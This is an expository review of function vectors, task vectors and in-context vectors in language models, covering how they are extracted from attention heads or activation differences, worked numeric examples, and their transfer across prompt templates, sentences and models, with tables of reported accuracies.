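# Function vectors and in-context vectors: transfer to new prompts, combination by addition, and tasks where they fail

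## How a task is extracted from a prompt as a vector

Function vectors and in-context vectors are lists of numbers that researchers compute from a large language model's internal activity and then feed back into it, so that the model performs a task without a description or examples of it in the prompt. Both came out of research on in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). The model has to process all the examples again for every new question, which is inefficient, and researchers only partly understand how in-context learning works inside the model. A vector that could replace the examples would help with both problems.

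In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", each complete pair is a demonstration and "big" is the query. A capable model continues with "small", although the word "antonym" appears nowhere in the prompt. The shortened prompt "big:" is a zero-shot prompt, which has a query but no demonstrations. Little in it favors "small" over a definition of "big" or a list of big things. Whatever the demonstrations supplied must have been present somewhere inside the model while it processed the longer prompt, and the methods below are ways of finding and moving it.

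### The residual stream and the attention heads

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that many of these experiments use, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 28 layers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

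h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that processes each position separately, and each a(ℓ,j) is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's state into a probability for every possible next token. In the antonym prompt, the last token is the colon after "big", so any information that makes "small" more likely has to reach that colon.

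Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the final colon, a head computes a score for every position up to and including its own, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on the earlier answers "cold", "short" and "late" carries information about them to the position where the model must produce the next answer.

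The demonstrations also have a less obvious effect on a head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive an exact identity for it:

output with demonstrations = w × (output with demonstrations masked) + b

The vector b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt. The demonstrations therefore add a term to the head's output and scale down what the head would have output without them. A fixed vector can imitate the addition but not the scaling, because the scaled part changes with the query, so it can only approximate the effect of the demonstrations.

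### Copying the last state: the task vector

The simplest recipe comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, say "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, dark:", and record the state of the final colon after some layer L. That state is the task vector. Then run the model on "big:" alone, and when the computation reaches layer L, overwrite the state of the colon with the recorded one. The remaining layers finish as usual. (Hendel and colleagues put an arrow where this example has a colon.)

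The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. By layer L, the state at the colon may hold information about the word before it, so a state recorded after "big" might simply contain "small". A state recorded after "dark" can help with "big" only through what it holds about the task. The later layers can still read "big" from its own position in the second prompt. To choose L, Hendel and colleagues tried each layer on a development set and found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes.

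Another experiment tested vectors that conflicted with the demonstrations in the prompt. With demonstrations that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, the model gave the past tense 96% of the time. Overwriting the last state with a vector for the "-ing" form made the model give the "-ing" form 95% of the time, even though the past-tense demonstrations were still in the prompt. The effect was weaker for letters, where a vector for "write in upper case" overrode demonstrations of "next letter in the alphabet" in 77% of cases. The vector evidently carries most of what the model uses to identify the task, at least for tasks this simple.

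"Task vector" can also mean the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's weights. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced that meaning, but it is not the one used here.

### Summing the heads that matter: the function vector

A copied state contains all the information accumulated at that position, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Todd and colleagues first averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed a zero-shot prompt, and the model produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. Next, they looked for the attention heads responsible, hoping for a cleaner signal.

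First they ran the model on 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and kept only the prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first. They then averaged each head's output at the last token over the kept prompts. For the antonym task, this average, ā, is what the head typically contributes when the model correctly produces an antonym.

Next they needed a prompt on which the model fails, so that there was something to repair. They shuffled the answers: "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:". The layout and the words are those of a good prompt, but no rule connects the pairs, and the probability of "small" falls. They then replaced the output of a single head with its average from the good prompts, left the rest of the model alone, and measured how far the probability recovered. This is the indirect effect of the head:

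IE(head) = P("small" | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced by ā) − P("small" | shuffled prompt)

They repeated the measurement on 25 shuffled prompts per task and averaged the results over prompts and tasks (18 tasks for GPT-J). This gives each of GPT-J's 448 heads one score, and the highest-scoring heads form a set A. They kept ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks stopped rising much beyond that number. For larger models they kept more, with 20 heads for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 100 for the 70-billion version. The ten heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend most to the answers in the demonstrations.

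The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of these heads on that task:

v = Σ ā, over all heads in A

The ranking pools all tasks, so the antonym vector and the English-to-French vector use the same ten heads and differ only in the averages. Outputs from different layers can be summed because every head writes into the same residual stream. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the last token's state at about a third of the model's depth, which is layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. On zero-shot antonym prompts, this gave 48.2% accuracy, about double the result from the averaged state. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences with no question-and-answer layout.

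Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the layers above it instead of carrying out the mapping itself. For antonyms, the vector can't be a fixed offset from one word's meaning to another's. If adding v to "big" gave "small", and adding the same v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would lead back to "big", so v would have to be zero. Their layer-by-layer results also fit this conclusion, since the vector has almost no effect when added near the end of the model, where few layers remain to carry out the computation.

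### Taking a direction from pairs of texts: the in-context vector

Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou proposed the in-context vector in 2023, mainly for style and tone. Later papers have restated and reworked their method. *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest formulas. It shares several authors with the original paper and uses the method to adjust how much a model reasons before it answers.

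The recipe starts from pairs of texts that differ in the wanted property, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. For the antonym task, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, paired a question and its right answer with the same question and a few random words, in effect "big: small" against "big: (random words)". The model processes both texts. For each, one records the last token's state at every layer, joins these states into one long vector, and subtracts the negative text's vector from the positive text's. Call the difference for pair i d(i). The in-context vector is the direction that the differences have most in common:

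r = the vector of length 1 that maximises the average of (r · d(i))²

Statisticians know this as the first principal direction. Because of the square, r and −r score equally well, so whoever uses the formula still has to make sure that r runs from the toxic text to the polite one. The vector then goes into every layer and every token position, multiplied by a steering strength λ:

h becomes h + λr, rescaled to the length that h had before

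The rescaling keeps the later layers from receiving states of unusual size. The procedure does not identify which heads cause the behaviour, so Brumley and colleagues class it as "top-down", in contrast to the "bottom-up" search for heads.

Since r has length 1 by construction, λ has to be chosen by trial. Brumley and colleagues tried a range of values for each task and found that the text degenerated when λ was too high, at a point that varied widely between tasks. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a single formula for the other two methods, h ← αh + λv. Function vectors use α = 1, which adds the vector to the old state, and task vectors use α = 0, which replaces the old state. Both normally use λ = 1. When Brumley and colleagues tried to vary the strength of function vectors, they got incoherent text and gave up the attempt.

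### A calculation with three numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream has three entries instead of 4,096 and the model has three heads, of which we keep two. On the shuffled antonym prompt, the model assigns "small" a probability of 0.10.

| Head | Output on two good prompts | Average ā | P("small") after replacement | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (1.2, 0.0, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.24 |
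| 2 | (0.0, 0.9, −0.1) and (0.2, 1.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.0, 0.0) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.0, 2.0) and (−0.1, 0.2, 1.8) | (0.0, 0.1, 1.9) | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Head 3 is excluded despite having the largest output, because replacing it hardly helps. The function vector is the sum of the first two averages, v = (1.1, 1.1, 0.1). If the colon in "big:" has the state (0.3, −0.5, 2.0) at the chosen layer, adding v gives (1.4, 0.6, 2.1). The third entry, which may hold information about the query or the layout, barely changes.

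A task vector would overwrite the colon's state with the one recorded after the dummy query. If the recorded state was (1.2, 0.7, 0.4), the colon's state would become (1.2, 0.7, 0.4).

For the in-context vector, suppose two pairs of texts give the differences (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0). They lie on one line, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). With λ = 2, the state becomes (1.5, 1.1, 2.0), and its length rises from 2.08 to 2.73. Shrinking it to the old length yields (1.14, 0.84, 1.53). Adding the vector and rescaling has reduced the third entry by about a quarter, which suggests why high strengths do damage.

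### What a test of such a vector measures

A vector's accuracy means little without baselines. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, set out three conditions to compare: the query alone, the query with the vector, and the query with full demonstrations. The first gives the model's unaided accuracy, and the third is the usual standard for success. On antonyms, Hendel and colleagues measured 19%, 74% and 80% in these conditions for LLaMA 13B, so the vector supplied 55 of the 61 points that demonstrations add. For GPT-J the figures were 43%, 68% and 78%, so the vector supplied only 25 of 35 points, even though accuracy with the vector was similar. Averaged over 18 tasks, Hendel and colleagues' vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that demonstrations give.

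Todd and colleagues report accuracy only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so it measures the share of an existing ability that the vector preserves. Results without this filter were similar. They also count an answer as correct if its first token is correct. By this measure, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts, averaged over six tasks, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers. Shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of word should come next, so the vector presumably has less to supply.

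Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is. If a vector leads the model to give "small" a probability of 0.4, it scores the same as demonstrations that lead to 0.9, as long as no other word is more probable. Kwon and colleagues therefore compare the model's whole distribution over possible answers with the one that full demonstrations produce, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On four text-classification benchmarks, lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, so it is useful where they are scarce.

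Most of the original figures come from models of 2023 and earlier. Xiong and colleagues have since run all three recipes on newer ones. Their results for translating single English words into French, in per cent, are these:

| Model | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 1.6 | 71.1 |
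| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 30.5 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.5 |

The in-context vector, here at strength 0.1, has no effect on this task, and tuning its strength did not help. The function vector is the best of the three on both Llama models but useless on the smaller Qwen model. The implementation may partly explain this difference, since Xiong and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on zero-shot prompts, not shuffled ones. But Da Silva and colleagues had already found the same unevenness when they tested task vectors and function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, even with a search of every layer for the best place to intervene.

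## Function vectors inserted into ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted the function vector for antonyms entirely from prompts that laid out every demonstration as "Q: hot", a new line, "A: cold". A vector that worked only on such prompts might encode little more than the layout. On their project page, however, they claimed in 2023 that function vectors are "surprisingly robust" in new contexts, including natural text. Their tests use prompts progressively less like the original, first removing the demonstrations, then changing the layout, and finally dropping the question-and-answer form altogether.

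### Without demonstrations, and in other layouts

Most of the results concern six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalizing its first letter, translating it into French, putting a verb into the past tense, making a noun plural, and naming a country's capital. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Query alone | Query with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations with vector |
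|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The largest model gains most on zero-shot prompts, but size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-NeoX is more than three times as large as GPT-J and does no better. Accuracy also varies widely around the averages from task to task. In a separate breakdown for GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for capitals and 70.5% for capitalization. It was between 44% and 49% for antonyms, plurals and French, and only 19.7% for the past tense.

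Todd and colleagues then tried 34 more tasks. In many of these, the model must pick an item from a list, such as the one fruit among several animals, so the answer is already in the prompt. Zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

To test a change of layout, they wrote 20 new templates. Some replace "Q" and "A" with "input" and "output" or with "x" and "f(x)", and one has just an arrow between the two words. The vectors still came from prompts in the original layout. On zero-shot prompts in the new templates, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector and 6.2% without it. With shuffled demonstrations, it averaged 76.2% with the vector and 32.3% without it.

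In zero-shot prompts, the vector adds 34 points with the new templates, compared with 52 with the original, so about a third of the gain disappears when only the labels and punctuation around the query change. Todd and colleagues describe performance with the two kinds of template as similar, which is generous for the zero-shot prompts. The standard deviation is 16.7 points around the 40.0% average, so some combinations of task and template must have done much worse.

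### Eight sentences in GPT-J

In the natural-text tests, Todd and colleagues put a query word into an English sentence, added the vector at the sentence's last token, and let GPT-J continue the text. After "When I think of sit, I usually", the unaltered model wrote "think of a chair", but with the antonym vector it wrote "think of stand".

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the right answer appeared within five tokens. The figures in brackets are for GPT-J without the vector.

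| Sentence | Antonym | Capitalize | Past tense | Plural | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 (1.5) | 94.3 (5.6) | 49.3 (0.0) | 82.9 (0.0) | 51.2 (0.0) |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 (0.3) | 84.5 (3.7) | 67.2 (0.1) | 72.2 (0.0) | 41.7 (0.1) |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 (0.0) | 76.1 (12.5) | 16.1 (0.7) | 36.0 (0.0) | 19.0 (0.0) |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "x" … it means | 46.0 (2.7) | 97.8 (6.8) | 55.8 (0.0) | 81.1 (0.0) | 45.6 (0.1) |
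| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 (2.4) | 81.5 (5.5) | 57.2 (0.0) | 77.0 (0.3) | 44.2 (0.3) |

Capitals needed different sentences, and here the model had ten tokens in which to name the city.

| Sentence | Capital |
|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited x, and | 56.7 (3.9) |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | 70.4 (23.2) |
| When you think of x, | 72.4 (7.4) |

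The vector raises accuracy in every cell, usually from near zero. None of these sentences contains an instruction to produce an antonym, a plural or a French word, so that information must come from the vector. This is the best evidence in the 2023 work that the vector encodes something more general than a prompt layout.

But the choice of sentence matters a lot for some tasks. "When I think of x, I usually" gives the lowest score for every task except antonyms, and for the past tense it gives 16.1%, against 67.2% for a sentence that differs by only a few words. One likely reason is that the answer can come immediately after "means", whereas "I usually" calls for a verb first. In sample completions with an English-to-Spanish vector, the model continued "pense sobre zapatos" for "shoes", translating "think about" before "shoes", and produced the mixture "think de encontrar" for "find". The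 extra words use up several of the five tokens before the answer can appear.

Meaning may also play a part, because the sentence is about the thing x, not the word "x". Someone who thinks of sitting may well think of standing, but it is odd to think of the word "sat", or of "shoes" on hearing "shoe". If this explanation is right, the antonym vector keeps its 61.1% because an opposite fits the sentence. Todd and colleagues did not test either explanation.

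### What the scoring can hide

As in the zero-shot tests, the queries are ones that GPT-J answers correctly after ten demonstrations. This filter removes words whose antonym or translation the model doesn't know. A score of 55.2% is therefore a share of the queries the model can already answer, and the share of all words could be lower. The filter can't have created the gap between the two figures in a cell, because both come from the same queries. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot GPT-J tests without the filter, accuracy dropped slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same, but that check didn't include the sentences.

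In the sentences, Todd and colleagues add the vector again at each token the model generates, so it has five or ten chances to produce the answer instead of the one it has in a zero-shot prompt. This may be why the past-tense vector scores much higher in most of the sentences than on zero-shot prompts, where it scored 19.7%. The scores don't show that sentences suit the vector better, or how often a single addition would have been enough.

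A simple text search then looks for the expected word anywhere in the five or ten tokens. A window like this is necessary for sentences like "I usually". The window is also fair to the unaltered model, which names the capital 23.2% of the time when the sentence recommends a place to visit. Most of the other baselines are close to zero, so accidental matches can't account for much of the results.

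Searching for the right word does not measure the quality of the text around it. With the capital vector, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Belarus by placing the traveller in Minsk, then did so again in the next sentence. In another completion, it recommended Rome as the capital of Italy and "the largest city in the world". Both completions count as successes. In their 2024 natural-text tests, Brumley and colleagues also accepted the right word anywhere in the output, but they added a measure of fluency that falls as the text becomes more repetitive.

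The search can also miss successes because it accepts only one answer per query. For "advertisement", the expected French word is "publicité", but Todd and colleagues' analysis of individual token probabilities shows that the vector also strongly raised the probability of the first tokens of "annonce", which is equally correct. For "wolf", the model answered wrongly, although the vector had made the beginning of "loup" far more likely.

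The same analysis shows that the capital vector favours the answer to the particular query, so the matches don't arise simply because it makes all capital cities more likely. With "Syria" as the query, the vector raised the log-probability of "Damascus" by 4.9, and those of "London" and "Moscow" by little more than 2.

### A synonym that comes out as an antonym

The last sentence in the larger table should be completed with a synonym, but the antonym vector made GPT-J complete it with an antonym. For "erroneous", the unaltered model continued with "wrong", while the model with the vector wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct". With the vector, it also gave "heal" as a synonym for "injure".

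This happened for 52.7% of the queries, nearly as often as after the neutral sentence 'The word "x", means', so explicitly asking for a synonym did little to prevent it. The 52.7% figure is less certain than those for the other antonym sentences, because its standard deviation over five runs was 11.0 points, compared with 2.4 to 4.6 for the others.

Todd and colleagues add their vector to the last token's state, which keeps what the sentence has contributed. To override demonstrations, Hendel and colleagues replaced that state with their vectors. Addition is a gentler intervention, but it still reverses the sentence in about half the cases.

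The vector works even in sentences that don't call for an antonym, but GPT-J doesn't adapt the wording to accommodate one. It fills the gap with a word that makes the statement false, whereas a person asked to include an antonym in this text could have written that "erroneous" is the opposite of "correct". In the sentence about a dictionary, GPT-J gives the meaning of "marriage" as "divorce". Such completions count as correct in the table because they are scored only on whether the antonym appears.

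### A one-word translation that carries on in French

The French vector comes from pairs of single words, but GPT-J sometimes keeps writing in French after the translated word. After "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J wrote "lien" and then continued in French, repeating the sentence it had just completed. After defining "knight" as "chevalier", it began a new paragraph with "Je lis un livre" ("I am reading a book"). In other cases it went back to English after the translated word, and once it mixed the two languages, explaining that "sky" means "ciel" "in français".

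Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector has captured more than the task in the demonstrations. They may be right, but the test setup could produce the same behaviour. They add the vector at every new token, which keeps pushing the model towards French. A French word in the text also makes further French more likely, with or without the vector. Adding the vector only for the first word would help to separate these explanations.

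Later work suggests that a translation vector carries a general signal about language. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), a study of how models copy words and meanings, attributes translation to two groups of attention heads. One group copies the meaning of a word, and the other helps the model produce the right language. The heads that make up function vectors belong to the second group, and disabling either group damages translation. If the same is true of GPT-J, the French vector is largely an instruction to write French, and nothing in it marks the end of a word.

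The signal may not be specific to French. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from English paired with French, German or Spanish, and added them to three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Across 120 English words, the vectors moved correct translations up the model's ranking of possible next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password" in Gemma 2 2B, the Italian "parola" gained the most, ahead of French and Spanish words. The ten most influential heads were also largely the same whichever language was paired with English, with eight of the ten shared in Gemma.

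Laiyk and colleagues point out that ranks are a weak measure, because a word can climb from 10,000th place to 5,000th and still have no chance of appearing. But their result also reveals a problem with accuracy scores, which give no credit to a model that answers with the Italian "parola" under a French vector, even though it has translated the word.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives further support. It reports that vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did, though the effect was clear only in the larger models. GPT-J's vectors must also hold something about their own language, however, because in the completions that Todd and colleagues print, the French vector yields French and the Spanish vector yields Spanish.

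### Where the vector did little

Function vectors failed most clearly in GPT-J on four tasks: giving a synonym, labelling the sentiment of a film review, naming an athlete's sport, and changing a word's first letter to lower case. Adding the vector to a zero-shot prompt had hardly any effect on these tasks, whichever layer Todd and colleagues chose. They had already excluded tasks that GPT-J did poorly even with demonstrations, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures.

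Todd and colleagues don't explain these failures. The failure on synonyms is perhaps the least surprising, since a word usually has several synonyms and only one counts as correct. The failure on lower case is harder to understand, because the task uses the same words as capitalization with inputs and outputs swapped, and capitalization is among the most successful tasks in every test.

In two of the four cases, the vector encodes the possible answers, but the model still doesn't choose the right one. Converting the vector directly into a ranking of tokens, as if it were the model's final state, puts "positive" and "negative" at the top for sentiment, and "basketball", "football" and "soccer" at the top for athletes.

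An experiment by Todd and colleagues on tasks where function vectors succeed is consistent with this. They constructed vectors that match a function vector's ranking of its top 100 tokens but can otherwise differ from it. On antonyms, the constructed vector scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real one. On capitals, the gap was smaller, at 58.1% against 83.2%. Matching the top tokens therefore helps on some tasks, but it isn't enough to reproduce the function vector's performance.

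In GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, a function vector can convey the list of possible answers without leading the model to the right one. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, subtracted each head's usual output from the capital vector and gave the model the result. Its top answer became a capital city for all 120 test countries, but the correct capital for only one. They describe this as a failure to bind the task to the query, and something similar may explain GPT-J's results with athletes.

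### Repetitions on other models

Adler and colleagues also repeated the original procedure on GPT-J. Their search recovered seven or eight of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues published, depending on the task. The published ten gave zero-shot accuracy of 86% for antonyms, 76% for capitals and 100% for the past tense, compared with at most 1% for ten random heads. This confirms the original finding that a few particular heads carry the task.

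The past-tense result is much higher than the original 19.7%. Adler and colleagues used different test words, and they doubled each head's average and added it at that head's own layer. Todd and colleagues had already noticed that adding the averages at their own layers helps with the past tense and hurts with French. The original score was probably low more because of the insertion method than because of what the heads contain.

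Newer models seem to need the vector scaled up. On Gemma 2 2B, Adler and colleagues multiplied the head averages by ten. Heads chosen by the original method then scored 90% on capitals and 79% on antonyms, but 53% on national currencies and 27% on national languages. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports working function vectors for the Qwen3 models and none for Gemma 3 on zero-shot prompts. The suspected cause is that Gemma 3's residual stream grows so large in the later layers that an ordinary vector has little effect.

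Larger multipliers are easy to justify when the test is a single answer but riskier in running text, where Brumley and colleagues got incoherent output when they varied the strength of function vectors. So good results on short prompts don't show that the same vectors would work in sentences on these models.

Tests in sentences have been much rarer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) includes sentence-like prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, but these prompts name the task, as in "The opposite of big is", so the vector has less to add than it did in the 2023 sentences. Even when a vector is tested on the same wording it was extracted from, success depends heavily on the model. The synonym vector, which did almost nothing in GPT-J, reached 74% in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. The capitalization vector reached 100% in the same Gemma model but only 6% in the base version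 of Mistral.

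## Moving a vector between eight wordings of one task

Todd and colleagues' sentences differed in grammar, length and topic at once, so their results can't show which changes in wording weaken a vector. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (April 2026), Mohammed Suhail Nadaf varied the wording more systematically, with eight templates for each of 12 tasks. Nadaf extracted vectors from every template and added them to prompts in the other seven. This gives 56 source-target pairs per task, or 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B).

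The templates come in four styles, with two of each. For antonyms, they include "The opposite of big is" (natural), "antonym(big) =" (symbolic), "What is the antonym of big?" (question) and "Given the word big, the antonym is" (formal).

### A different recipe for the vector

Nadaf calls these vectors function vectors, but they aren't sums of attention-head outputs. For each template, the model processes 15 queries twice, once after five demonstrations in the same template and once alone. At a given layer, the vector is the difference between the average states:

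v = average state with demonstrations − average state without demonstrations

Nadaf then multiplies v by a steering strength and adds it at that layer while the model processes a zero-shot prompt.

Because the mean-difference method doesn't search for the heads responsible, v contains everything that typically differs between the two kinds of prompt. That includes the task, but it may also include a general effect of seeing examples, such as a tendency to answer immediately with a single word. The head search of Todd and colleagues partly guards against this because its shuffled prompts also contain examples. Nadaf tested only the mean-difference method, so the results may not hold for vectors built from heads.

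### Accuracy on the same wording and on others

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. "Upper case" means writing the whole word in capitals.

| Task | Query alone | Vector, same wording | Vector, other wordings | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 76 |
| Synonym | 20 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 58 |
| Country to capital | 8 | 66.5 | 63.2 | 84 |
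| English to Spanish | 56 | 83.3 | 65.6 | 86 |
| Object to colour | 3 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 49 |
| Past tense | 50 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 96 |
| Plural | 45 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 88 |
| Upper case | 7 | 41.3 | 34.8 | 86 |
| First letter | 17 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 26 |

Averaged over these nine tasks, accuracy is 28% for the query alone, 61% with the vector on the wording it came from, 56% with the vector on other wordings, and 72% with demonstrations. The vector therefore gives about three-quarters of the improvement that demonstrations give, and about two-thirds on other wordings. On the other five models, changing the wording lowers accuracy by 2 to 6 points on average. Nadaf left out tasks where the vector scored below 10% on the wording it came from, which removes three of the 12 tasks for this model.

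Translation into Spanish is the clear exception. The vector adds 27 points of accuracy on its own wording but only 10 on the others, where it raises accuracy from 56% to 65.6%, so it loses almost two-thirds of its effect. The antonym vector loses none of its effect, although the baseline for antonyms is similar.

These are the best results from a sweep over layers and strengths, and Nadaf scored each setting on the 50 test prompts themselves. Choosing the best of many settings this way favours the vector over the demonstrations, which may partly explain why the vector beats them on first letters. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the vector scores 74.8% and five demonstrations score 15%. A score as low as 15% also suggests that the demonstrations, or the scoring of the answers, did not suit the task.

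The vectors almost never reduced a task's average accuracy below that of the query alone, but they may still have harmed individual queries. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering often had the opposite of its intended effect on individual examples.

### Style doesn't matter, but the sentence does

Nadaf found no sign that a vector from one natural-language template works better on the other natural-language template than on a symbolic one. On the base Llama model, average accuracy was 42.4% between templates of the same style and 43.8% between templates of different styles. Differences were equally small on the other models, and none was statistically significant.

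The test isn't very sensitive, because accuracy varies so much between tasks. The reported statistics for the base Llama model are consistent with a same-style advantage of about 6 points. But no model scored higher within a style than across styles, so a large advantage is unlikely.

The individual wording matters far more. On the base Llama model, upper-case vectors scored 90% with "The uppercase version of big is" and 0% with "big in uppercase is", even though each vector was tested on the template it was extracted from. For capitals, "The capital of France is" gave 86%, and "France's capital city is" gave 22%. For plurals, six of the eight templates gave 100%, but "cat in plural form is" gave 16%.

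These poor wordings all begin with the query word, as does the worst antonym template, "big has the opposite meaning of", which scores 10%. Such templates may yield poor vectors, or the model may answer poorly in them whatever vector it is given. Accuracy on a vector's own wording can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What predicts whether a vector will transfer

Nadaf reports that a vector's accuracy on its own wording strongly predicts its accuracy on others, with a correlation ranging from 0.80 in the base Mistral model to 0.93 in the base Gemma model. On this view, most transfer failures occur because the template used for extraction yields a vector that is weak on every wording, including its own.

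Some of this correlation comes from pooling the data. Plurals are easy in most wordings and synonyms are hard in most, so pooling the tasks produces a correlation even if the choice of template has no effect. The calculation also seems to count each pair once per layer, since it includes 4,616 pairs for the base Llama model when only 672 are distinct. This adds to the correlation because a vector added at an unsuitable layer will fail on every wording. The correlation is a good reason to check a vector on its own wording first, but it is weaker evidence that, for a given task and layer, the best-scoring template produces the vector that transfers best to other wordings.

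Pooling had already given a misleading result in a pilot study, where Nadaf tested whether cosine similarity predicts transfer. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of length, and is 1 for the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the base Llama model, its correlation with transfer accuracy was −0.572, which made it look as if more similar vectors transferred worse.

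The pilot covered only three tasks. The vectors for capitalization and for flipping sentiment didn't work at all, but they closely resembled one another. The antonym vectors worked and were less alike. Pooling the tasks therefore produced a steep downward trend in performance as similarity increased, although the correlation within each task was only between −0.15 and +0.25. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

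With 12 tasks, the strong negative correlation between cosine similarity and transfer accuracy disappeared, and the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. The task accounts for 40 to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and cosine similarity accounts for at most 1.1 percentage points more. Within a single task, the correlation can be positive or negative. In the base Llama model, it was +0.28 for the upper-case task and −0.35 for the first-letter task.

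Cosine similarity is an unreliable predictor for other reasons too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that orthogonal perturbations steered models almost equally well, so two vectors can differ greatly in direction and still have much the same effect. A high similarity also doesn't guarantee the right effect. A forum post, *The imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors meant to move a month forward by a fixed number of months in Llama 3.2 3B. When the demonstrations used only four different months, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a similarity of about 0.99. Adding the worst of these vectors raised accuracy from 8% to 26%, but in 95% of cases the model named a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift.

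All of Nadaf's templates call for an open answer. For the same relation, a vector taken from open questions can be nearly orthogonal to one taken from multiple-choice questions, so results for eight open wordings may not extend to a new type of question.

### Two failures and two wrong predictions

Two tasks, spelling a word backwards and rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment, gave poor results on most models. Accuracies are again in per cent, and the vector is tested on the wording it came from.

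| Model | Reversal: query alone | Reversal: vector | Reversal: demonstrations | Sentiment: query alone | Sentiment: vector | Sentiment: demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0 | 2.8 | 7 | 4 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 5 | 18.5 | 47 | 6 | 14.0 | 3 |
| Gemma, base | 4 | 8.5 | 28 | 2 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 34 | 39.3 | 26 | 3 | 19.8 | 1 |
| Mistral, base | 0 | 3.0 | 15 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
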